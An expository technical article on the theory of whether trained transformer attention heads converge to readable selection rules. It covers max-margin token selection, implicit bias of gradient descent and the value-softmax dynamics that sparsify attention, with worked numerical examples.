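# Do trained attention layers converge to readable selection rules? What the theory guarantees

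## What attention weights are and what it means for them to converge to a rule

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the type of neural network behind present-day language models, moves information from one place in its input to another. For each position in a sequence, an attention layer computes a weighted average over the positions available to it. The weights depend on the input and on matrices learned in training. According to *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention for machine translation, so that a system could draw on different parts of the source sentence for each word it produced. Earlier systems had compressed the whole sentence into one fixed-size vector. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues then built the transformer, which drops the recurrence used in earlier models. They also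 published some of their model's attention patterns and remarked that many seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence.

People have inferred rules from such patterns ever since. For certain structured tasks, theorists can now prove that training moves the weights towards a rule that can be stated in one sentence, such as "attend to the previous token". How much such a proof guarantees depends on which quantity converges and what it converges to.

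### One attention head

The input is a sequence of n tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The network has one vector for each token in the vocabulary (its embedding) and another for each place in the sequence (a position encoding). Position i is represented by xᵢ, the sum of the embedding of the token at that position and the position's encoding. A transformer with neither position encodings nor a mask classifies every reordering of its input the same way (Lin and Barcelo, 2025, *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*).

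An attention head consists of three trained matrices, Q, K and V. They turn each xᵢ into a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vector vᵢ = Vxᵢ. In the standard definition, which Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, set out in full, the head then takes three steps for each querying position i:

- attention logits, or scores: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, one number for each position j, where d is the length of the query vector;
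- attention weights: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), the softmax of the logits, which makes them non-negative with sum 1;
- output: cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, the weighted average of the value vectors.

Dividing by √d keeps the logits from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large logits make softmax's gradients almost vanish. Q and K affect the logits only through their product, so we can combine them into a single key-query matrix W = QᵀK/√d and write sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀWxⱼ. Much of the theory is stated directly in terms of W.

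Language models usually add a mask that sets the logits of later positions to minus infinity, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Real models also run many heads in parallel (the original transformer had eight per attention layer), each with its own matrices and attention pattern.

### The logit gap and hard attention

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them does not change the attention weights. How sharply a head selects therefore depends on the gap between the largest logit and the rest.

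If one of ten positions has a logit that exceeds the other nine, all equal, by a gap g, its attention weight is eᵍ/(eᵍ + 9). A gap of 0 gives 0.10, the even split; a gap of 2 gives 0.45, a gap of 5 gives 0.94 and a gap of 7 gives 0.99. Softmax gives every unmasked position a positive weight, so the weights are one-hot (1 at one position, 0 elsewhere) only in the limit of an infinite gap.

A lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives a logit gap that is enough to bring the weights close to that limit. If the largest of n logits exceeds every other by at least ln(n − 1) + ln(1/ε), every weight is within ε of its one-hot value. For ten positions and ε = 0.01, the gap is 6.8, in line with the figures above. The required gap grows with input length, which is one reason a pattern that is sharp on short sequences can blur on long ones.

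Theorists often study the limit itself, which they call hard attention. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on a single top-scoring position and breaks ties by a convention, such as taking the leftmost. Average-hard attention splits the weight evenly among the positions tied for the top score. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that softmax approaches average-hard attention when the logits are divided by a temperature that falls to zero. Multiplying the key-query matrix by a growing factor has the same effect, which is how training can approach hard attention without changing the softmax.

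However, a network may not need to come close to hard attention. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that if all value vectors have entries of −1, 0 or 1, a weight above 2/3 on the target is enough for the following layers to reconstruct what hard attention would have delivered. An entry of 1 at the target yields more than 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 in the average, while an entry of 0 yields less than 1/3 in absolute value. In the ten-position example, a score gap of about 2.9 is enough.

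### Selection rules

A selection rule is a short statement of which positions receive the attention weight, given the input and the querying position. It can select positions by their place in the sequence (a positional rule) or by the tokens they hold (a content rule). The tables below show one rule of each kind on the sequence red, blue, red, blue, under a strict mask, which lets each position attend only to earlier ones. Each row is a querying position, and each column is a position it may attend to.

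The positional rule "attend to the previous token":

| | 1 (red) | 2 (blue) | 3 (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (blue) | 1 | – | – |
| 3 (red) | 0 | 1 | – |
| 4 (blue) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The content rule "attend to the earlier token that matches this one":

| | 1 (red) | 2 (blue) | 3 (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (blue) | 1 | – | – |
| 3 (red) | 1 | 0 | – |
| 4 (blue) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(Position 2 has only one place to attend to, so its row is the same under any rule.)

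Key-query matrices for both rules are easy to write down. Let each xᵢ have one block for the token and one for the position, with a separate coordinate for every token and every position. A matrix that pairs position i with position i − 1, with strength λ, gives the previous position a logit of λ and all others 0. A matrix that pairs each token with itself, with the same strength, gives every matching token a logit of λ. In both cases, which entries are nonzero determines the rule, and λ determines how sharply the head follows it. The encodings in real transformers are less cleanly separated, but Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoidal position encodings because the encoding at a fixed offset is a linear function of the current one, which they hoped would make attending by relative position easy to learn.

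The second table would look the same if the rule were "attend two places back", so one pattern on one input cannot show which rule a head follows. Moving the tokens around can distinguish the rules, and *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) bases its definitions on this test. A head acts positionally on an input, at a given query, if the logit at each earlier position stays the same however the tokens there are permuted. It acts symbolically (by content, in the terms used here) if each token keeps its logit wherever it moves. If the first two tokens of the example are swapped, the weights of positions 3 and 4 move with those tokens under the content rule, but stay where they were under "attend two places back". The paper also proves that a head can satisfy both conditions on the same input only if all these logits are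 equal, in which case the head selects nothing.

The definition permutes only the attended tokens, so a positional rule may still depend on the querying token. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a task where a number in the sequence says how many places to jump back. Jumping back by the number at the querying token is a positional rule, even though the target varies with that number.

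### What converges in training

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ (here the entries of Q, K and V) to reduce a loss L(θ), which measures the error on the training data. Gradient descent does this in steps, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where η is the step size. Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and theorists favour it because it is often easier to analyse. When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the method still ends up at some rather than others. This tendency is called the method's implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys what researchers know about it.

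"Training converges" can mean that the loss, the parameters or only the direction of the parameters converges. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference for a linear classifier, which labels a point x by the sign of w · x, on data that some w classifies without error. Under the usual logistic loss, scaling up any w that gets every point right lowers the loss further, so there is no finite optimum. The loss converges to zero at a rate of 1/t after t steps, but the parameters do not converge, because the length of w grows like log t. The direction w/‖w‖ converges to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin, though for almost all datasets its error shrinks only like 1/log t. Between step one million and step one trillion, the bound on the loss falls by a factor of a million, while the bound on the error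 in direction halves. The limiting direction also depends on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues stress that an adaptive method such as Adam, which Vaswani and colleagues used to train the transformer, has a different bias.

For an attention head, we can track the attention pattern as well as the key-query matrix. If the matrix grows without bound while its direction settles, and that direction gives one position a strictly higher logit than the others, the gap grows in proportion to the matrix and the pattern tends to one-hot. If the direction leaves two positions tied for the highest logit, and no smaller term in the matrix breaks the tie, they share the weight. If the matrix converges to a finite value, the pattern converges to a soft one. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence in direction for a head with a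 single trainable query. The limit is again a max-margin direction, but the tokens it selects are sometimes better only than their neighbours.

A falling loss does not guarantee this kind of convergence. In a simple example, the input has ten positions. Nine are blank, and one, chosen at random, holds a plus or minus sign that the model has to report. All logits are fixed at zero, so every attention weight stays at 0.1. Blanks have value 0 and the two signs have values u and −u, where u is the only trainable number. The output is then u/10 or −u/10, and the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−u/10)). Gradient flow increases u without bound, and the loss goes to zero roughly as 100/t, where t is training time. The model learns to report the sign correctly on every input even though its attention stays uniform, because the blanks' zero values contribute nothing to the output.

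Convergence to a rule is therefore a strong claim. The attention pattern must converge to the one the rule prescribes for every input in the task's range, not just for a plotted example.

### Four questions about a pattern

One can ask four things about the attention that comes out of training, and a proof that answers one of them may leave the next wide open:

- Concentration: does nearly all the weight move onto one or a few positions?
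- Rule recovery: are those the positions on which the task's answer depends?
- Uniqueness: is this the only pattern that would compute the same function?
- Faithful reading: does the interpretation that a person puts on the pattern correctly say what the model's output depends on?

Attention weights can concentrate on one position without recovering a selection rule. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) gives an example. Its model has a trainable score and a trainable value vector for each position, a fixed target, and no input, so no position is more relevant than another. Equal weights could fit the target as well as putting all the weight on one position. Yet if the scores start out equal, gradient flow on the logistic loss sends all the weight to the position whose random initial value vector agreed best with the target.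 The loss goes to zero, but a different random start could have selected a different position.

The plus-and-minus-sign task shows that a head can recover the rule without being the only head that gives the right answers. With a logit gap of 7 at the marked position, the head outputs 0.99u or −0.99u, and it attends to just the position that determines the answer. The flat head gives the same answer as this head on every input.

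Even when only one attention pattern can produce a layer's output, the natural interpretation of that pattern can be wrong, and researchers have long disputed whether attention explains a model's predictions at all. Suppose the first of two layers shifts every token one place to the right, so that the vector at position 5 holds only the token from position 4. The second layer has to output the value vector at position 5. If the value vectors are linearly independent, the only weights that can do this are 1 at position 5 and 0 elsewhere. Changing the fourth token affects the answer but changing the fifth does not, so it would be wrong to conclude from these weights that the answer depends on the fifth token.

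A similar problem occurs in trained models. In the jumping task, Urrutia and colleagues followed an input whose last token was a 2. In layers 1 and 2, the last position already attended most strongly to the position two steps back, as the rule requires, but no information flowed from there because the letter the model needed had not yet reached that position. Only layer 3 copied the letter. Someone looking at the attention pattern in layer 1 would have identified the right position but misunderstood what the layer was doing.

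## Training the scores alone: convergence to the widest-margin selection

The clearest convergence results are for a head when training changes where it attends but not what it does with the tokens it attends to. Tarzanagh and colleagues studied such a head, with a single trainable query. The tokens it ends up selecting depend on the data and on where training starts.

### The model

The head sorts inputs into two classes. Input i has T tokens, xᵢ₁ to xᵢT, and a label Yᵢ of 1 or −1. Token t has a key kᵢₜ, and the head compares every key with the same trainable vector p. In a real transformer, p could be the query of a classification token, an extra token that designers add to every input and whose output they use for the prediction. The attention logit of token t is kᵢₜ · p, and softmax turns the logits into attention weights aᵢₜ. A fixed vector v, the readout, then converts the weighted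 average of the tokens into one number:

f(Xᵢ) = Σₜ aᵢₜ (v · xᵢₜ)

The sign of this number is the predicted label. Training lowers the average of ℓ(Yᵢ f(Xᵢ)) over the n training inputs, where ℓ is a strictly decreasing function such as the logistic loss.

Because v never changes, each token has a fixed usefulness, which Tarzanagh and colleagues call its score: γᵢₜ = Yᵢ (v · xᵢₜ). A token score differs from an attention logit. The logit determines how much the head attends to a token, while the token score measures how far attending to it moves the output towards the correct label. Multiplying the output by the label gives

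Yᵢ f(Xᵢ) = Σₜ aᵢₜ γᵢₜ,

a weighted average of the token scores. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the loss on an input is lowest when all the attention weight sits on the token with the highest score. This is the optimal token of that input.

The analysis also covers a head with a fixed query and a trainable key-query matrix. If the starting points match and the step size is rescaled, gradient descent on the matrix exactly reproduces gradient descent on p. However, the query must be the same for every input, unlike in ordinary self-attention.

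### Why the query grows, and in which direction

Softmax weights become one-hot only as the logit gaps go to infinity. So if some query gives every optimal token the highest logit in its input, the loss tends to its infimum as that query is scaled up without bound, but no finite query reaches it. The question is then which direction the trained query p takes as it grows.

The answer comes from a separation problem that Tarzanagh and colleagues call ATT-SVM, after the support vector machine, a classical method for separating two classes of points by the widest margin. ATT-SVM separates tokens within each input instead. Choose one token αᵢ in every input, and then

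minimise ‖p‖ subject to p · (kᵢαᵢ − kᵢₜ) ≥ 1 for every input i and every token t other than αᵢ.

The solution, p*, is the shortest query that gives each chosen token a logit at least 1 higher than every other token in its input. Scaled to length 1, p* guarantees each chosen token a lead of at least 1/‖p*‖, called the margin, and no other query of length 1 guarantees as large a lead.

Suppose the chosen tokens are the optimal ones, and let m be their margin. A query of length R in the max-margin direction leaves at most T·exp(−mR) of the attention weight on the wrong tokens of any input. A query of the same length in another direction gives the chosen token a smaller lead in score in at least one input, say (1 − δ)mR for some positive δ, and leaves at least exp(−(1 − δ)mR)/T of the weight on the wrong tokens there. The ratio of the second amount to the first grows exponentially with R, so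 the max-margin direction has the lower loss once the query is long enough.

The exponential in this argument comes from softmax, so the result does not depend on the exact form of the loss. It holds even for ℓ(u) = −u, whereas the max-margin direction of Soudry and colleagues' linear classifier comes from the exponential tail of the logistic loss. The loss does affect the path p takes during training. In a simulation with two inputs whose optimal tokens had different scores, Tarzanagh and colleagues found that p was initially biased towards the higher-scoring token under ℓ(u) = −u and towards the lower-scoring one under the logistic loss.

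ATT-SVM does not always have a solution. If all labels are 1 and the key matrix is invertible, a solution that selects the optimal tokens always exists, because some query ranks the tokens in the same order as the readout. With mixed labels, that query ranks the tokens of the negative inputs from worst to best, and whether another query selects the optimal token in every input depends on the data.

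### What gradient descent reaches

A theorem about the regularisation path formalises the argument above, which compares the best queries of each length. The path is the sequence of queries obtained by minimising the loss over all p with ‖p‖ ≤ R as R grows. If every input has a single optimal token and ATT-SVM can separate those tokens, the path converges in direction to the max-margin query that selects them. The theorem requires nothing else of the token scores.

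Gradient descent follows the local slope rather than searching all queries of a given length, and Tarzanagh and colleagues could prove much less about where it leads. If all the non-optimal tokens within each input have the same score and the steps are small enough, p grows without bound from any starting point. If there is also only one training input, p converges in direction to the max-margin query for the optimal token.

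A single training input is a severe restriction, but Tarzanagh and colleagues give a counterexample with just two inputs of two tokens each, in two dimensions. A case with simple numbers shows why. Let the better token's key minus the worse token's key be (1, 0) in input 1 and (−2, 1) in input 2. A query (r, 0) with large r then selects the better token in input 1 with a lead of r, but the worse token in input 2 with a lead of 2r. Each input pushes the query with a strength roughly proportional to the weight on its lower-scoring token, which is about exp(−r) for input 1 and exp(−2r) for input 2. Input 1 therefore keeps pushing the query along (1, 0), and the mistake in input 2 never gets corrected. A query in the direction (1, 3) would select the better token in both inputs.

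Whether gradient descent can converge to a selection depends on the selected tokens' neighbours. In the ATT-SVM solution for a given selection, optimal or not, a token is a neighbour of the selected token in its input if its logit is lower by exactly 1, the smallest gap allowed. The selection is locally optimal if every selected token has a higher token score than all its neighbours. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges in direction to the max-margin query of a locally optimal selection if the initial p is long enough and close enough to that direction.

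### An example with three tokens

The keys in this example come from an illustration by Tarzanagh and colleagues. One input with label 1 has three tokens: A with key (−0.1, 1), B with key (1, 0) and C with key (0, 0). Let their token scores be 1, 0.5 and 0, so that the head should select A. Solving ATT-SVM for each possible selection gives:

| Selected token | Token score | Solution of ATT-SVM | Neighbours | Locally optimal |
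|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (−0.10, 0.99) | C | yes |
| B | 0.5 | (1, 0) | C | yes |
| C | 0 | (−1, −1.1) | A and B | no |

B qualifies despite having a lower token score than A because A is not its neighbour. Under the query (1, 0), B's logit is 1, C's is 0 and A's is −0.1, so A trails B by 1.1. Under a long query (r, 0), C's weight is about exp(−r) and A's is only about exp(−1.1r). Moving weight from C to B lowers the loss, and so does moving weight from B to A. But C has exponentially more weight than A, so the gradient mostly reduces C's weight, which lengthens the query along (1, 0).

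We can solve for the paths of gradient flow in this example by hand. From a start at (r, 0), the flow ends at B only if r exceeds about 24. A head that starts at zero selects A. From (10, 0), B already has 99.99% of the attention weight, but the query eventually changes direction and selects A. From (30, 0), it keeps selecting B. So we cannot tell from a nearly one-hot pattern during training which token the head will finally select.

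If B's score drops to 0, B ties with its neighbour C and is no longer locally optimal. Training then leads to A from every starting point. This agrees with the theorem for a single input whose non-optimal scores are equal.

### Could training settle anywhere else?

Tarzanagh and colleagues also prove a converse. It concerns the path traced by minimising the loss over ever longer queries within a narrow cone around a given direction. If the token scores within each input all differ and the keys have no special alignment, this path does not converge to that direction unless it is the max-margin direction of a locally optimal selection. The theorem does not establish where gradient descent converges. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, point out that gradient flow might still converge to a direction that is neither locally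 optimal nor max-margin.

Experiments suggest that this is rare. Tarzanagh and colleagues ran normalised gradient descent, which takes steps of equal length, on random problems with four inputs of six tokens, with 1,000 trials for each of several dimensions between 2 and 500. In two dimensions, the head often failed to settle on one token per input, because no query could separate suitable tokens. In higher dimensions, it almost always settled, and the selection was almost always locally optimal. In fewer than 1% of the problems, a selected token had a neighbour with a higher token score, usually only slightly higher. The share of runs that reached the globally best selection rose with the dimension.

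### Self-attention with a different query for each input

*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to self-attention, where the query comes from the input itself. Let zᵢ be the querying token of input i and W the key-query matrix, so that token t has the logit zᵢᵀWxᵢₜ. The separation problem is now to find the smallest matrix W such that zᵢᵀW(xᵢαᵢ − xᵢₜ) ≥ 1 for every input i and every token t other than αᵢ.

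The norm that defines "smallest" depends on how one trains the head. If training adjusts W directly, the regularisation path converges to the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. If training adjusts the key and query matrices separately, as in real transformers, the path converges to the solutions with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This is because the nuclear norm of W equals the minimum, over all ways to write W as a product of two matrices, of half the sum of their squared Frobenius norms.

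The two norms can rank the same matrices differently. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has Frobenius norm 1.41 and nuclear norm 2. If a matrix has 1.6 as its only nonzero singular value, both norms are 1.6. The first matrix is therefore smaller in Frobenius norm, while the second, which has lower rank, is smaller in nuclear norm. Training keys and queries separately changes the matrix that the path approaches, but the optimal tokens are selected under either norm.

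These statements about norms again concern regularisation paths. For gradient descent, *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proves convergence only when training adjusts W directly. Near a locally optimal direction, the result is the same as before. The proof of convergence to the globally best selection assumes that the first step from zero separates the optimal tokens from the rest, and that all later steps keep them apart by at least a fixed margin relative to the size of W. When training adjusts keys and queries separately, the evidence that gradient descent follows the nuclear norm is experimental.

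Higher dimensions appear to help gradient descent find the globally best selection. In random problems with five inputs of five tokens, the share of runs that found it approached 100% as the dimension grew. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* suggests an explanation. In high dimensions, every non-optimal token tends to trail the optimal one by exactly the minimum gap. If every wrong selection also has an optimal token among the neighbours of one of its wrongly chosen tokens, no wrong selection is locally optimal. The paper conjectures, without proof, that gradient descent then converges to the best selection for almost all datasets. When the best selection had a small margin or was impossible to separate, gradient descent in these experiments tended towards a worse selection with a wider margin.

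### Convergence from any direction, with rates

A guarantee that holds only near the solution is of limited use to someone who starts from random weights. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, found data on which training succeeds from any initial direction, provided the initial weights are small. They keep the readout fixed and train W on any number of inputs, under two conditions:

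- Within each input, all non-optimal tokens have the same token score.
- Tokens from different inputs are nearly orthogonal, except that the optimal tokens of inputs with the same label point in similar directions.

In the main example, the optimal token contains one signal vector in every positive input and another in every negative input, and the remaining tokens are random noise. The near-orthogonality then holds with high probability if the dimension is at least on the order of n²T², up to logarithmic factors.

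The proof has to rule out the failure in the two-input example, where one input's mistake persisted because the other input had more influence on W's updates. Vasudeva and colleagues divide the training inputs by how well the current W satisfies the separation constraints. They show that whenever W violates the constraints for an input, the attention weight on that input's optimal token cannot fall. Inputs that W separates badly therefore keep a strong influence on its updates, while those it already separates well contribute exponentially less. Once W is large, each step moves it almost as far along the max-margin direction as along its own direction, so W gradually turns towards the max-margin direction.

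With normalised gradient descent, the error in W's direction shrinks at least as fast as t^(−3/4) after t steps, much faster than the logarithmic rate for a linear classifier trained with ordinary gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent slows down as softmax saturates and the gradients vanish, but with normalised steps W grows in proportion to t, so the attention weight on the optimal token approaches 1 exponentially fast. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size also converges to the best selection on such data.

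### Training the readout or the embeddings as well

So far, a fixed readout has determined the best token before training starts. If the readout also learns, the token scores change with it, so the best selection needs another definition. Tarzanagh and colleagues define it as the choice of tokens that lets a linear classifier separate the inputs by label with the widest margin. They assume that mixing in any other token shrinks this margin. Under this assumption, as the limits on the lengths of p and v grow, p converges in direction to the solution of ATT-SVM for those tokens, and v to the widest-margin classifier on them.

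The assumption is strict, because some inputs usually lie further than the margin from the boundary between the classes, and mixing a little of another token into such an input does not shrink the margin. If the head still ends up selecting one token in every input, p converges to the solution of a problem with looser constraints. The selected token's score must exceed the others by at least 1 only in the inputs that determine the classifier's margin. In the remaining inputs, it must be no lower than the others. The attention pattern is still one-hot, but the direction of p depends on which inputs were hard to classify.

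Both of these results describe regularisation paths. Vasudeva and colleagues prove one for gradient descent itself, on a specific kind of random data. All tokens are Gaussian, the optimal token has a larger norm than the others, and the label depends on the optimal token alone. They normalise the steps and shrink them over time, more quickly for W than for the readout. On inputs of two tokens, W converges to the max-margin direction, though with an error that shrinks only like 1/log t, and the readout reaches at least about a quarter of the widest possible margin. For longer inputs, they need the non-optimal tokens to keep equal scores at every step. (When each position has a freely trainable value vector, training can concentrate attention for no reason in the task, as the example of Varre and colleagues showed.)

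Wu and colleagues keep the readout v fixed and train the embeddings instead. This brings the theory closer to language, because a word now has the same embedding wherever it occurs. For each word s in the vocabulary, they define a signed frequency αₛ as its number of occurrences in positive texts minus its number in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens. Starting from random embeddings, a single gradient step with step size η changes the embedding of s by approximately (η/2)αₛv. The embeddings of words that predict the label therefore align with the readout, in proportion to how strongly and how often those words predict it.

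Wu and colleagues then freeze the embeddings and train p by gradient flow. They assume that each text contains exactly one word that occurs only in texts with its label, while every other word occurs equally often under both labels. With high probability over the random starting values, p grows without bound. They also assume, but do not prove, that the direction of p converges. If it does, the limit selects all the label-predicting words and is the max-margin direction for the words it selects, even if gradient flow does not start near that direction. The limit may also give some, but not all, irrelevant words the same score as the predictive ones, so that they share the attention weight. A further condition on the margins rules out such ties.

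For ten texts of ten words each, the theorem's conditions require a step size of at least 40,000 and an embedding dimension above 10⁸⁹. The behaviour itself does not seem to require such large values. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of one-layer and two-layer models on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. In both datasets, the words that occurred mostly under one label, positive or negative, received the highest attention logits.

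### Heads that should not select a single token

One-hot attention is optimal in these models because the output is a weighted average of token scores. If a nonlinear function follows the attention layer, a mixture of tokens can be better than any single one. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* shows this with a readout that subtracts λ times the squared length of the head's output. Averaging orthogonal tokens shortens the output, which reduces this penalty. If two orthogonal tokens of length 1 have scores 1 and 0.9, and λ is 0.2, the best attention weights are 0.625 and 0.375, a logit gap of only 0.51.

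For such cases, the paper proposes that W splits into two parts. One part grows in a max-margin direction and suppresses the tokens the head should ignore. The other stays finite and sets the proportions among the remaining tokens. The paper does not prove this, but in simulations with a small neural network after the attention layer, the prediction matched the trained matrix with an average correlation above 0.99 in the higher dimensions tested.

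Next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on, leads to the same kind of split. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2024) proves that the regularisation path of one self-attention layer converges in direction to the solution of a separation problem called Graph-SVM, while another component of the key-query matrix converges to a finite value. With the usual log loss, gradient descent converges globally in this setting. A selection rule for such a layer has to state which tokens are selected and how they share the weight.

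### Other optimisers

Practitioners usually train transformers with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, rather than with plain gradient descent. The newer optimiser Muon treats each weight matrix as a unit. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves margin results for several such methods, including Adam, but only for linear models, and names self-attention as future work. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks whose output scales by a fixed power when all the parameters grow by the same factor. Softmax attention does not scale this way, because doubling p sharpens the attention pattern instead of multiplying the output. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) notes that such results for nonlinear networks generally guarantee only a stationary point of the margin problem,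 which may not be its best solution.

The nearest extension for attention itself in this literature is to mirror descent, a family of methods that includes gradient descent. Wu and colleagues list a 2024 paper on it by Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan among the works that connect attention to a max-margin problem.

On linear models, Adam tends toward the solution whose largest absolute entry is smallest when it uses the full dataset at each step. If this carried over to attention, the query that selects A in the three-token example would be (−0.91, 0.91) instead of (−0.10, 0.99), a very different direction that selects the same token. It would still be unclear whether Adam would reach A from a given start. The norm that Adam minimises can also depend on how many examples it processes at each step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam,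 when it processes one example at a time, converges to the same max-margin classifier as gradient descent.

### Sparse attention in a vision transformer

Tarzanagh and colleagues also looked for the behavior their theory predicts in a full-sized model. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, from scratch for 400 epochs (passes through the dataset) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. They averaged the classification token's attention weights over the model's 12 heads and measured how widely the average spread over the 256 patches. The measure, 1/Σₜaₜ², is 256 when attention is uniform and 1 when all the attention is on one patch. Attention was spread out at first and became sparser during training, while the Frobenius norm of the last layer's key-query matrix grew.

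This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. Scaling up almost any fixed key-query matrix makes softmax sharper, even if the matrix does not point in a max-margin direction. Tarzanagh and colleagues did not compare the trained matrix with a solution of ATT-SVM. They also did not compute token scores, which have no obvious definition when many layers train together, so they could not check whether the selected patches were optimal. They say only that the salient patches correspond conceptually to the optimal tokens.

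### When the selection is a readable rule

In all the results with a fixed readout, the best token is the one the readout favours, and the favoured tokens need not have anything else in common. Gradient descent converged to max-margin selections even in the random problems described above, where the tokens, labels and readout were all arbitrary. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proves that if the dimension is at least n and at least T − 1, then for almost every dataset and any choice of one token per training input, some key-query matrix selects those tokens, even if the choices follow no pattern.

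One can always describe a trained head of the original kind as attending to the token whose key has the largest dot product with p. This is a readable selection rule only if the tokens with large dot products share a property one can name. In the data of Vasudeva and colleagues they do by construction, since the optimal tokens carry their class's signal vector. They also do in the texts of Wu and colleagues, where the rule is to attend to words that occur under only one label. But that rule describes the training set rather than what the words mean. If "popcorn" happened to appear only in favourable reviews, and was the only such word in each of them, a head that converged as the theorem describes would attend to "popcorn".

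## Training scores and values together: sparse attention the task does not require

With a fixed readout, some tokens are more useful than others before training starts, and a head lowers its loss by attending to them. In a real transformer the value vectors are trained too, so training can also make a position useful. Varre and colleagues show how this happens with an example in which attention concentrates on a position that the task does not favour.

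### The value-softmax model

Each of the model's p positions has a trainable logit sᵢ, which gives it the attention weight aᵢ, and a trainable value vector vᵢ. The loss depends only on the output c = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, which should point along a fixed target vector b of length 1. The logistic loss is

L = log(1 + exp(−b · c)),

which falls towards zero as b · c grows.

If every value vector equals 5b, the head outputs 5b whatever its attention weights are. A one-hot head also outputs 5b if the position it selects has the value 5b. Any preference for one-hot weights must therefore come from the training method.

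### How values and logits reinforce each other

Let uᵢ = b · vᵢ be the usefulness of position i. It corresponds to the token score in the fixed-readout model, but here it changes during training. Then b · c is the weighted average usefulness, ū = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−ū)).

A small increase in ū lowers the loss by g = 1/(1 + exp(ū)) per unit. The average ū itself rises by aᵢ per unit of uᵢ and, because of softmax, by aᵢ(uᵢ − ū) per unit of sᵢ. Under gradient flow, therefore,

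duᵢ/dt = g aᵢ

dsᵢ/dt = g aᵢ (uᵢ − ū).

(Varre and colleagues print both equations with a minus sign in their main text. With those signs the loss would rise, and the general form later in their appendix has the plus signs.)

The second equation implies that a position's logit rises if the position is more useful than average and falls if it is less useful. The first implies that a position becomes useful faster the more attention weight it has. Suppose ten positions start with equal logits, one with usefulness 0.1 and the others with 0. At first, all ten become more useful at the same rate, g/10, but the logit of the more useful position rises at a rate of 0.009g while the other logits fall at 0.001g. That position therefore gains attention weight, so its usefulness starts to grow faster than the others', which widens the gap between the logits further. Varre and colleagues liken the process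 to replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a type spreads when its fitness exceeds the population average.

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the same feedback loop for a layer with many queries. Training adjusts each value vector to suit the queries that attend to it most. If different queries require different outputs, the value vectors specialise, and attention concentrates on a different position for each group of queries.

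### One-hot in the limit, but slowly

Varre and colleagues assume that all logits start equal and that no two positions are equally useful at the start, which holds almost surely for random value vectors. They then prove three things about gradient flow on the logistic loss:

- The positions never change order, either in usefulness or in attention weight.
- The difference in usefulness between any two positions keeps growing.
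- The loss goes to zero, and the attention weights converge to one-hot on the position that was most useful at the start.

The proof of the first two results compares two positions, i and j, where i is more useful at the start, and tracks the product (uᵢ − uⱼ)(exp(−sⱼ) − exp(−sᵢ)). The product starts at zero because the logits are equal, and the two equations imply that it only increases. Neither factor can therefore be zero after the start, so the positions cannot change order. Position i always has more weight than position j from then on, which makes uᵢ − uⱼ grow.

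For the third result, let G be the accumulated gradient, which is the integral of g over the training time so far, and let δ be the smallest initial difference in usefulness. The ratio of any losing weight to the winning weight is at most

1/(1 + δG/p).

The accumulated gradient G grows without limit, but only like log t. With ten positions, an initial difference of 0.1 and G = 14, the bound is 1/1.14, or about 0.88, so the theorem does not yet exclude a nearly even split.

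Nor is the bound merely pessimistic here. If we solve the equations numerically for the ten-position example, the ratio at G = 14 is 0.81:

| Weight of the leading position | Accumulated gradient | Training time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.12 | 14 | 45 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 29 | 230 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 33 | 1,300 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 42 | 13 million | below 0.000001 |

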